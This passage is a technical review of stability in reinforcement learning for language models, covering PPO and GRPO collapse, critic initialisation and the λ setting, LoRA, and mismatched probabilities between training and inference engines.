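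A smaller model can be more stable than a larger one. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, with two seeds each. The smallest reached the highest accuracy and stayed closest to its reference model, while the two larger ones had occasional spikes in KL divergence. But the smallest had already been trained for reasoning, and before GRPO it solved 71% of a separate set of harder problems, compared with 12% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15% for the largest. Its KL divergence also stayed lowest on science questions, where its accuracy was the worst of the three.

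*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that RLHF's average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. Large models may be more dependable to train, but the size of these gains isn't evidence that they are.

These experiments suggest that the quality of the starting model explains failed runs better than parameter count does. Most of the experiments used GRPO with checkable answers, so this conclusion is less certain for PPO with a learned reward model.

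### Low-rank adapters

University groups often use LoRA because PPO needs so much memory. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

W + (α/k)BA

Training changes only B and A, two narrow matrices whose shared dimension k is called the rank. The factor α scales their effect. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) offers some evidence that LoRA does not make PPO unreliable. The paper used LoRA to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with PPO on two GPUs instead of eight. It tested seven setups for restraining the policy, including one with no KL penalty, and ran each three times. The average win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 ranged from 46.7% to 49.8%, compared with 37.0% for the SFT model and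 46.7% for AlpacaFarm's PPO model, which was trained without LoRA.

Probably none of these 21 runs failed badly. If one had fallen back to 37%, the other two in its group would have had to average nearly 52% to reach even the lowest group average. Counting all 21 as successes gives an exact 95% upper limit of 16% on the failure rate, if Sun and colleagues reported every run and all seven versions were equally reliable. This is some of the best public evidence that a university group with little hardware can run PPO dependably, but the group started with AlpacaFarm's working code, SFT model and reward model, which spared it much of the search for good settings.

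LoRA may even make PPO more stable. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, removing the KL penalty did no harm, and they suspect that LoRA itself keeps the policy close to its starting point. They couldn't afford full training, so they couldn't test this. LoRA also adds settings that a newcomer can get wrong. Leaving α at the software's default of 1 instead of 64 lowered performance by about 6 points, more than half of PPO's gain over the SFT model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full training, especially the learning rate.

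*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full training at three model sizes. The Google team used PaLM 2 models and a form of REINFORCE with a critic instead of PPO. For each task, they trained policies of all three sizes with the same reward model. The table shows the policies' share of correct actions when operating a device, and the win rate of their summaries of Reddit posts against those of a fixed baseline model.

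| Task and model size | SFT model | Full training | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device actions, smallest | 24.3% | 11.7% | 14.6% |
| Device actions, middle | 48.5% | 52.4% | 69.4% |
| Device actions, largest | 77.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% |
| Summaries, smallest | 16.0% | 48.4% | 31.7% |
| Summaries, middle | 33.6% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Summaries, largest | 50.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

On device actions, the smallest model ended up worse than it started both with and without LoRA, so LoRA wasn't the cause. On summaries it improved a great deal, so it wasn't simply too small for reinforcement learning. It also started far behind the others on both tasks, so these results don't separate the effect of size from that of starting quality. The shared reward model may have scored the smallest model's device actions badly because they were unlike the data it was trained on, as Anthropic suspected with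 its own small models.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a finding that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. Sidahmed and colleagues found an exception, in which reinforcement learning with rank-1 LoRA left their largest model's score on device actions unchanged at 77.7%.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would independently vary the number of parameters, the quality of the starting model, LoRA or full training, and 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. It is hard to give a small and a large model the same starting quality, but a team could do so by using a pretraining checkpoint of the large model from when it performed no better than the fully trained small one. Every run would use PPO, the same code and the same reward model, and independent judges would decide which models were usable. The team would also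 have to tune the learning rate separately for each combination, since a single rate would favour some of them.

Four factors with two levels each give 16 combinations, and running each combination four times takes 64 runs. Each factor splits these runs into two groups of 32. If the factors act independently, groups of that size are enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 40% about 80% of the time. At 56 machine-hours per run, the figure for PPO in *Tulu 3*, the experiment would take about 3,600 machine-hours, not counting the search for learning rates.

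Nobody appears to have run a PPO-based RLHF experiment that separates the effect of model size from that of the starting model's quality. Sidahmed and colleagues tested different model sizes with and without LoRA, but didn't match the starting models. Shen and colleagues tested combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, but used GRPO on chess puzzles. Bansal and colleagues, also using GRPO, found that some random seeds failed when training started from a weak model, but didn't report how many.

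## Whether the value function is the unstable part

PPO has to train a critic alongside the policy, and many people who find PPO unstable blame the critic. The DPO and SLiC-HF papers both named it as a possible cause in 2023 but did not measure its errors. In the 3-billion-parameter tuning log, the critic's loss spiked before or during each collapse, but the critic may not have been the cause, since its predictions also get worse when the policy suddenly writes different text. Better tests came in 2025, when several developers applied PPO to long mathematical reasoning and found that the result depended heavily on how they trained the critic.

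### How a critic's error reaches the policy

The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, so the critic has to learn from one number what to predict after each of hundreds or thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains why this is especially hard when a model reasons at length before answering. The model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer doesn't reliably predict whether the final one will be right.

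A wrong prediction then becomes a wrong advantage, and λ determines how much damage it does. Suppose a correct answer of 300 tokens earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 at first, wrongly drops to 0.3 after the eleventh token and stays there until the end. All the one-step errors are zero except −0.2 at the eleventh token and +0.7 at the last one, where the reward arrives. The first token's advantage is

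A = −0.2 λ¹⁰ + 0.7 λ²⁹⁹

With λ = 1, this is 0.5, the observed reward minus the critic's first prediction, and the mistake at the eleventh token cancels out. With λ = 0.95, the second term is less than a millionth and the advantage is −0.12. PPO then makes the first token less likely, even though the answer was correct.

Setting λ = 0.95 also harms the critic's training, because the critic's target is the advantage plus its earlier prediction. With λ = 1, the target for the first prediction is 1, the reward the answer earned. With λ = 0.95, it is 0.38, so the critic learns to predict a lower value at the start of a correct answer. Almost all of that target comes from the critic's later predictions, including the wrong ones.

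The problem grows with the length of the answer. At λ = 0.95, a token 20 places before the end receives 36% of a prediction error made at the end, and a token 100 places before it receives 0.6%. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, where summaries had at most 53 tokens, the first token would have received about 7% or more. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so at this λ their early tokens would receive almost none of the error.

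With λ = 1, an inaccurate critic does less harm. The advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the token, so a wrong prediction shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same amount. This makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. Even with an accurate critic, updates are noisier at λ = 1 than at lower values, so PPO needs more answers per update to average out the noise.

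### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance applied PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used two common RLHF choices, λ = 0.95 and a critic that started from a reward model. The model's answers became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of the test problems. A fixed rule checked the final answers regardless of length, so the shortening had to come from how PPO assigned advantages.

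Yuan and colleagues traced the shrinking answers to how the critic was initialized. Reward models tend to give unfinished answers low scores, so the predictions of a critic that starts as a copy of one rise with each additional token. If they rise by 0.01 per token, then at λ = 0.95 these false gains add up to an advantage of about 0.2 for a token far from the end, but only about 0.01 for a token next to the end. They argue that PPO then favours early tokens over late ones, which shortens the answers.

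The paper proposes two fixes. Before PPO begins, the critic trains for 100 steps with λ = 1 on answers from a fixed policy. During PPO, the critic keeps λ = 1 and the policy uses a lower value. With both fixes, the model solved 41.9% of the problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The paper's introduction reports a larger improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% comes from a run that allowed twice as much text.

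The length of the critic's pretraining affected the results. After 100 steps of PPO, the model solved 20.6% of the problems if the critic had first trained alone for 50 steps, 30.1% if it had trained for 100 and 25.1% if it had trained for 150. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learns the scale of the rewards and only later which tokens help. Very short pretraining might therefore teach the critic little more than the scale.

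They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. The model solved 34.3% of the problems with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Even the lowest of these scores was more than five times the original PPO score.

The paper's test of using one λ for both networks probably set it to 1 rather than 0.95, because three of its four scores are identical to those of the run with a policy λ of 1. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a pretrained critic goes back to λ = 0.95.

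*VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance project, made seven changes to PPO that together raised the AIME score from 5 to 60, then removed them one at a time. Without critic pretraining, the score fell to 11 and the model collapsed as it did with ordinary PPO. Without separate λ values, the score fell to 33. Removing any of the other five changes lowered the score by 5 to 15 points. Three repeated runs of the full version all peaked at 60 or 61, and none crashed.

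The ByteDance results also show that PPO can depend heavily on a critic if the critic is good enough. In *VAPO*, the policy's λ depends on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At either length, the critic's prediction error at the last token is multiplied by only about two billionths when it is added to the first token's advantage. The first token's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions, and training was still stable.

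### Conflicting advice on λ

A simpler recipe also worked in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, with no critic pretraining and no KL penalty. The critic started from the same pretrained model as the policy, with a random output layer, so it didn't inherit a reward model's tendency to give unfinished answers low scores. Reward and answer length rose steadily at four model sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. With λ = 0.95, reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable.

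DeepSeek found much the same when it compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with λ = 1 came close to it. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a reason to prefer GRPO, which has no λ to tune and needs less memory. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes a project in which PPO with λ = 1 clearly beat GRPO, though only on one set of logic puzzles.

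Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) give the opposite advice in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, where they call a λ below 1 critical for robust PPO training. They trained 1.5B and 7B parameter models on eight mathematics problems with λ = 0.95, and the answers became much shorter without a large loss of accuracy. They also report two runs with λ = 1, each on four problems.

In one of these runs, the model never solved any of the problems, so every answer earned −0.5. From about step 100, the critic's training target grew exponentially. Setting λ = 1 is unlikely to explain this, because the target should then equal the observed reward, −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues' formula for the target leaves out the first one-step error. When that term is included, the critic's predictions cancel and only the reward remains. Something else must have made the target grow, perhaps a KL penalty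 counted as part of the reward or a software bug.

In the other run, the model could sometimes solve the problems. The target briefly drifted in the opposite direction and then recovered. The answers did get shorter, but over many more steps than with λ = 0.95. The run is therefore evidence that λ = 1 can be slow, but not that it makes training collapse.

Fatemi and colleagues also argue theoretically that if the critic's prediction changes by at most ε from one token to the next, the average error is at most roughly εT/2 for an answer of T tokens with λ = 1, and at most ε/(1 − λ) with a lower λ. For ε = 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, these bounds are 5 with λ = 1 and 0.02 with λ = 0.95.

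But the error can reach 5 only if the critic's predictions move in the same direction at every token, which would change them by 10 in total. The rewards in these experiments lie between −1 and 1, and if the critic's predictions do too, the advantage with λ = 1 cannot exceed 2, however long the answer is.

| Work | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.95 | Answers shrank; 5.6% on AIME |
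| Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% on AIME |
| *VAPO* | 1 | Depends on length | 60% on AIME; no crash in three repeated runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.95 | Slow and fluctuating |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Steady at four model sizes |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.95 | 0.95 | Considerably worse than GRPO |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 1 | Close to GRPO |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.95 | Steady on eight problems |
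| Fatemi and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Unstable or slow, on four problems each |

Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Fatemi and colleagues generated eight answers to each of four problems, or 32 per step. Hu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 per step. If the noise in different answers is independent, the larger batch makes the average update about 16 times less noisy. This reduction matters most when λ = 1, so a small research group that copies λ = 1 without the large batch may see slow, erratic training.

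The best setting also depends on the task. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested PPO on standard control problems and found that relying on the critic's predictions hurt performance at balancing a pole on a cart but was essential for a simulated running robot. The usual λ = 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. When a language model gets one score at the end, there is less noise to remove, but the score has to be carried back further.

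### Collapse without a critic

If the critic were the main cause of instability, GRPO, which has no critic, should be more stable than PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, dropping the critic to reduce the resources needed for training. *Search-R1* (2025) compared the two methods by training models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to use a search engine. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO remained stable. Their final rewards were similar.

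Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. Their models could search Wikipedia several times before answering a question, and were rewarded if their answer exactly matched the expected one. They trained two sizes of Qwen model, each in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps for all four.

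Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In one example, the question was who won Australia's 2015 rugby league final. Two answers used nearly the same search and found the same pages, but one ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other with "North Queensland", which the exact-match rule counted as wrong. GRPO therefore penalised a good search in the second answer. By about step 140, around 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct answer.

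Shared openings alone aren't enough to cause a collapse. Suppose two of five answers are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82, so the advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. If all five answers began with exactly the same words, the updates to those words would cancel.

The balance changes when wrong answers use less likely wording, because unlikely tokens cause larger updates. Those updates also make similar wording in correct answers less likely, since the network represents similar text in similar ways. As the probabilities fall, the model writes more unlikely text, which leads to still larger updates. Search results add to the problem because the model didn't write them and is less certain how to continue after reading them.

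Between steps 60 and 120, the reward kept rising while the probability of correct answers fell, so the reward curve showed little sign of the coming collapse. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became huge and the reward collapsed. Deng and colleagues also applied single GRPO updates to saved models. For models saved between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions they tested.

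To prevent the collapse, they penalised any update that made a search or answer less likely, unless its advantage was negative. A weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and one 20 times as strong prevented it. This supports their explanation, but such a penalty also restrains the policy in general, and another restraint might have worked equally well.

The explanation for PPO's better record is less certain, because Deng and colleagues relied on the results from *Search-R1* rather than running PPO themselves. A critic could in principle recognise a good search and give it a positive advantage even if the final answer is wrong, but only if λ is below 1. With λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, every token in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage as long as the critic's predictions stay above zero, much as in GRPO. So λ = 1, the setting that made PPO dependable in mathematics,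 removes much of this protection.

PPO can also collapse on search tasks. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025), PPO's performance collapsed on two of the same question sets, and changing how PPO weights and scales its updates prevented this. GRPO was unstable there too, and a similar change to the scaling stabilised it. This suggests that the instability in both methods has a shared cause unrelated to the critic.

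Methods without a critic don't all collapse either. *ProRetrieval* (2026) compared GRPO with its variant DAPO, neither of which has a critic, on a 4-billion-parameter model that writes small search programs. On shopping data, both peaked at a score of about 0.81. GRPO then got worse after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO remained stable. The researchers attribute DAPO's stability to letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more and keeping the sampled answers varied. On email data, both methods were stable.

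GRPO has another weakness when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, because only the KL penalty then affects the policy. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on four problems that their model couldn't solve, some answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. On eight easy problems, the model stopped improving once it solved them all. A large and varied set of prompts mostly hides this weakness, since some prompts in each batch will have both right and wrong answers.

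### From checked answers to human preferences

These language-model experiments all used tasks with known correct answers, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. None tested a learned model of human preferences on ordinary conversation, so they don't directly show how PPO-based RLHF behaves.

The arithmetic of λ also applies to RLHF, because it depends on the length of the answer and not on the source of the reward. In Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF runs, λ = 1 gave the highest reward, which fits. The bias from the critic's initialization should carry over too, since RLHF recipes often initialize the critic from the reward model. But conversational answers are usually much shorter than mathematical reasoning, which probably makes both problems milder. This may be why Zheng and colleagues found that the critic's initialization made little difference in the end, while at ByteDance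 it made the run fail.

In RLHF, the per-token KL penalty can dominate the updates to early tokens unless the critic has learned to predict the reward model's score. With λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate for a token 100 places from the end gives the next token's penalty a weight of 95% but the reward model's score a weight of only 0.6%. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by setting the penalty to zero, because they believed their rule for checking answers could not be exploited the way a learned reward model can. An RLHF team that did the same would risk over-optimisation, and a better critic would not prevent it, since the critic helps the policy raise the reward.

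GRPO's problem with tied rewards should be less common in RLHF. A reward model gives graded scores, typically between −4 and 4 according to *VAPO*, so two answers rarely get exactly the same score. The problem with shared openings could still occur, since two conversational answers may begin almost identically and get different scores. But none of the experiments here tested whether this leads to collapse when the text contains no search results.

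Removing the critic changes the kind of instability more than it eliminates it. GRPO has no critic to initialise badly and no λ to set wrongly, which helps newcomers. But training can still collapse when every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the policy can exploit a flawed reward model as easily as it can under PPO.

There is too little evidence to show whether PPO or GRPO fails more often. PPO didn't crash in any of the three repeated *VAPO* runs, but its failure rate could still be as high as 71%. GRPO collapsed in all four of Deng and colleagues' set-ups, which implies a failure rate of at least 40% if each set-up was equally likely to fail. These ranges overlap, and the runs were on different tasks.

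## Training infrastructure and mismatched probabilities

PPO and GRPO both divide a token's new probability by the probability it had when the policy generated it. GRPO drops the critic, but that doesn't help if the older probability is wrong. It is often slightly wrong in large training systems, which generate answers with one program and train with another, often on different machines. The copy of the model that generates the answers may also be several updates old.

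### Two programs with the same weights

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so modern systems typically use an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute the updates with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both engines run the same network but do the arithmetic in different orders. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The batch size can also change the order, so even a single engine may give the same text different probabilities at different times.

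Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With identical weights, the training and inference engines produced clearly different token probabilities, and for certain tokens one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model's solution to a competition problem. The inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. In a smaller model, the average difference was tiny, but the log probabilities of the most extreme tokens differed by about 1, which means their probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

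The software has to record one of the two numbers as the "old" probability. Many programs use the number the training engine recomputes. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, so the check for faulty ratios before the first update doesn't detect that a slightly different model wrote the answer. Other programs use the inference engine's number, and the ratio starts away from 1, as it does with dropout.

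Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio into two factors:

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

Here μ is a probability from the inference engine and π is one from the training engine. The factor π_old / μ_old is the training–inference mismatch. The factor π_new / π_old measures staleness, or how far the policy has moved since it generated the answer. If the mismatch is 1.10 and the staleness is 1.15, the full ratio π_new / μ_old is about 1.27, which is outside PPO's usual limit of 1.2. A program that recomputes the old probability with the training engine compares only the 1.15 to the limit, so it doesn't clip the update.

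### From 1% per token to a factor of 21,000

If the training engine gives every token a probability 1% higher than the inference engine does, the difference is hard to notice on any single token. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so over 1,000 tokens the two engines' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

Errors that go in both directions partly cancel. If each token's error is 1% up or down at random, the typical error over 1,000 tokens is a factor of about 1.4. Short answers also accumulate less error. Over a 50-token summary, a 1% error that is always in the same direction grows to a factor of 1.6, and a random one to about 1.07.

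PPO and GRPO never multiply these errors together, because they apply the ratio to each token separately. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, show that this is an approximation. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ_t, then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

For ten tokens with a 1% error each, the sum is 1.10 and the product is 1.105. For 1,000 tokens, the sum is 11 and the product is about 21,000. Treating tokens separately therefore works well when the mismatch is small and the answers are short, or when the errors mostly cancel.

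As with dropout, clipping limits the damage from a single token only when the advantage is positive. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.001, which the program recorded as the old probability, and the training engine gives it 0.01. The ratio is 10, so with a negative advantage the token counts ten times as much as it should. If the program instead recomputed the old probability with the training engine, the ratio would not reflect the mismatch, and clipping could not limit its effect.

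A common remedy is to multiply each update by π_old / μ_old, which corrects for the text having come from a different distribution. Since this factor can be enormous, programs either cap it or drop the text when it exceeds a limit, for each token or for the whole answer. With a limit of 3 for whole answers, the program would keep the answer with random errors and drop the one that is off by a factor of 21,000.

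### Tracing collapse to the mismatch

*When Speed Kills Stability*, a post by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, is the best-known account of a collapse from this cause. It describes four failed GRPO runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools over several turns. Each step used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 prompts, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training went well for a while, then the updates suddenly became huge and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, ruling out staleness there, so the team began to suspect the engines.

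*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025) summarises further results from that work. The KL divergence between the engines depended on the type of graphics processor, and was at most 0.001 on Nvidia's H20, up to 0.01 on the L20 and between 0.01 and 1 on the A100. Training that collapsed on L20s could become stable immediately when the team resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. This is a strong clue that the hardware contributed to the collapse, because the algorithm and data stayed the same. Dropping answers with too large a correction factor also stabilised training, and the reward rose above its pre-collapse peak. The ByteDance team has since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting some readings of the figures.

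*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the number format. In bfloat16, the format most language models are trained in, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. FP16, an older 16-bit format, covers a much narrower range, but its next number after 1 is about 1.001. Because FP16 rounds more finely, rounding errors cause smaller differences between the two engines' probabilities.

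They tested this on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%. They ran the GRPO versions in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
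| GRPO, correction capped for each token | bfloat16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed later |
| GRPO, answers dropped above a limit | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with correction | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

ByteDance's remedy, the version that drops answers, scored 34% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 39% for training in FP16, and required about 25% more computation to train. Li and Liu (2025) explain that a mismatch does harm through bias, which pushes the policy towards the wrong solution, and through noise, which stops it from learning. This fits the table, where the capped correction is biased and collapses, and the correction for whole answers is noisy and slow.

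Changing the format didn't make the starting model any better at mathematics, so the gain must have come during training. In another run, Qi and colleagues kept bfloat16 for training and switched only the inference engine to 32-bit numbers. That run was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 also helped with low-rank adapters, a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Some published comparisons of reinforcement learning methods may therefore have measured how well each method tolerates rounding errors.

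*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the cleanest test. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, so they could remove the mismatch without changing anything else. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with REINFORCE, using one update per batch. With the ordinary engine, the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, and the score on AIME problems fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.75 and the AIME score to 0.53.

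They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The exact engine kept the reward around 0.93. With the ordinary engine and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after about 1,665 steps. When the program recorded the inference engine's probabilities instead, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Two more seeds led to the same conclusion.

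Recording the right probability isn't enough because the update is still based on the training engine's version of the model. In another test, the researchers checked after each of the first ten updates whether tokens with a positive advantage had become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The probabilities of 17.3% of tokens had moved the wrong way with the ordinary engine, compared with none with the exact engine.

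Rounding may not fully explain the mismatch, though. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch also depends on the weights the model has reached in training, and that smaller updates suppress it. A team that fixes a collapse by lowering the learning rate may therefore never learn that the mismatch between its engines contributed to it.

The developers of vLLM and the training library TorchTitan demonstrated exact matching on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, with a slowdown that Lu puts at about 2.4 times. Using the same number format in both engines is a partial remedy that takes less compute. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that training in bfloat16 while generating in an 8-bit format caused a mismatch that got worse as mixture-of-experts models grew. Using the 8-bit format for both removed the part of the mismatch caused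 by the difference in formats, even though 8-bit numbers are much less precise than bfloat16.

### Answers from an old copy of the model

Even when the engines match perfectly, the answers used for training can be stale. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out that finishing each batch of answers before training on it keeps training stable but wastes hardware, because every processor has to wait for the longest answer in the batch. Asynchronous systems keep generating answers during training, so some answers come from an old copy of the policy.

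Song and colleagues measured how much staleness plain GRPO can tolerate. They updated the copy of the model that generates answers only once every S training updates, and tested S = 8, 16 and 32 at each of four constant learning rates η. They ran all 12 combinations on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. The two sizes gave identical results. The table shows the number of updates before each run collapsed.

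| Updates between refreshes (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with Sη of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse t followed

t × η = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

The optimiser takes steps of roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size, so Sη reflects how far the policy can move from the copy that generates its answers. The proposed explanation is that once this distance is large enough, each update tends to reinforce the previous ones, so the policy drifts steadily in one direction and collapses after travelling a certain total distance. How far it travels depends on η and the number of updates, but not on S.

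The relation predicts that doubling the interval between refreshes halves the highest safe learning rate, and that staler data won't make an unstable run collapse any sooner. The lower learning rate can cancel out the gain from asynchronous training. In the tests, the highest stable learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁷ at an interval of 8 and 8 × 10⁻⁸ at an interval of 32, so the policy needs 2.5 times as many updates to move the same distance at the longer interval.

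The seed hardly affected whether a run collapsed, so a team with unstable settings can't fix the problem by trying more seeds. For the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32, Song and colleagues ran three seeds at each of the four rates in the table, and at each rate all three collapsed in the same batch. At four lower rates, all 12 runs were stable for 500 updates. Pooling the 12 runs on each side of the boundary gives exact 95% intervals for the failure rate of at least 74% at the higher rates and at most 26% at the lower ones.

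The numbers don't apply to other models. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on different data, the product of collapse time and learning rate was twice as large. Other teams have seen similar collapses. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed when its answers were ten steps old, even with the best correction the researchers had found. A few answers dominated the updates. For example, if four answers have correction factors of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the batch contains about as much information as 1.6 equally weighted answers.

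In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) nevertheless made GRPO work with much staler data. They made 1,024 updates before generating new answers, whereas GRPO programs commonly make about four. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the policy moved so far that clipping removed many tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the policy learned quickly at first but later collapsed.

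They traced the collapse to answers with a negative advantage in which one token had become at least 10,000 times less likely than when the old policy wrote it. Removing only that token didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after it did. The current policy would almost never get as far as those later tokens, but GRPO still updates them at full strength because it weights each token only by its own ratio. Treating tokens separately is therefore a weakness when the probability mismatch comes from staleness, as it is when the mismatch comes from rounding.

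Their method drops any such answer entirely. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, and training was 1.53 times as fast on average. A full run of 4,096 updates refreshed the answers four times instead of 1,024.

This result also limits how far Song and colleagues' boundary applies. At an interval of 1,024, their relation predicts a highest safe learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 30 times lower than any rate they tested. Yet the run with the usual clipping range levelled off without collapsing. The boundary describes plain GRPO in one set-up, and a better rule for discarding answers can shift it substantially.

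### Developers report their own collapses

Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that GRPO often leads to "catastrophic and irreversible model collapse" in very large models. The team's replacement, GSPO, uses one probability ratio for the whole answer. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a consistent change of 1% per token over 1,000 tokens gives 1.01 instead of about 21,000. The team credits GSPO with improvements in its Qwen3 models.

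Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable to this mismatch. If two experts have nearly equal scores for a token, a rounding error can change which one is chosen and send the token through different weights. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the inference engine's choices of experts and forced the training engine to repeat them, which prevented collapse in their experiments.

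Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba tested two versions of this remedy on a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of processor-hours. With one update per batch, a simple policy gradient that corrected for the mismatch was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, stable training needed both clipping and the remedy. However, the remedy can make the model train with experts that its own router would not have selected.

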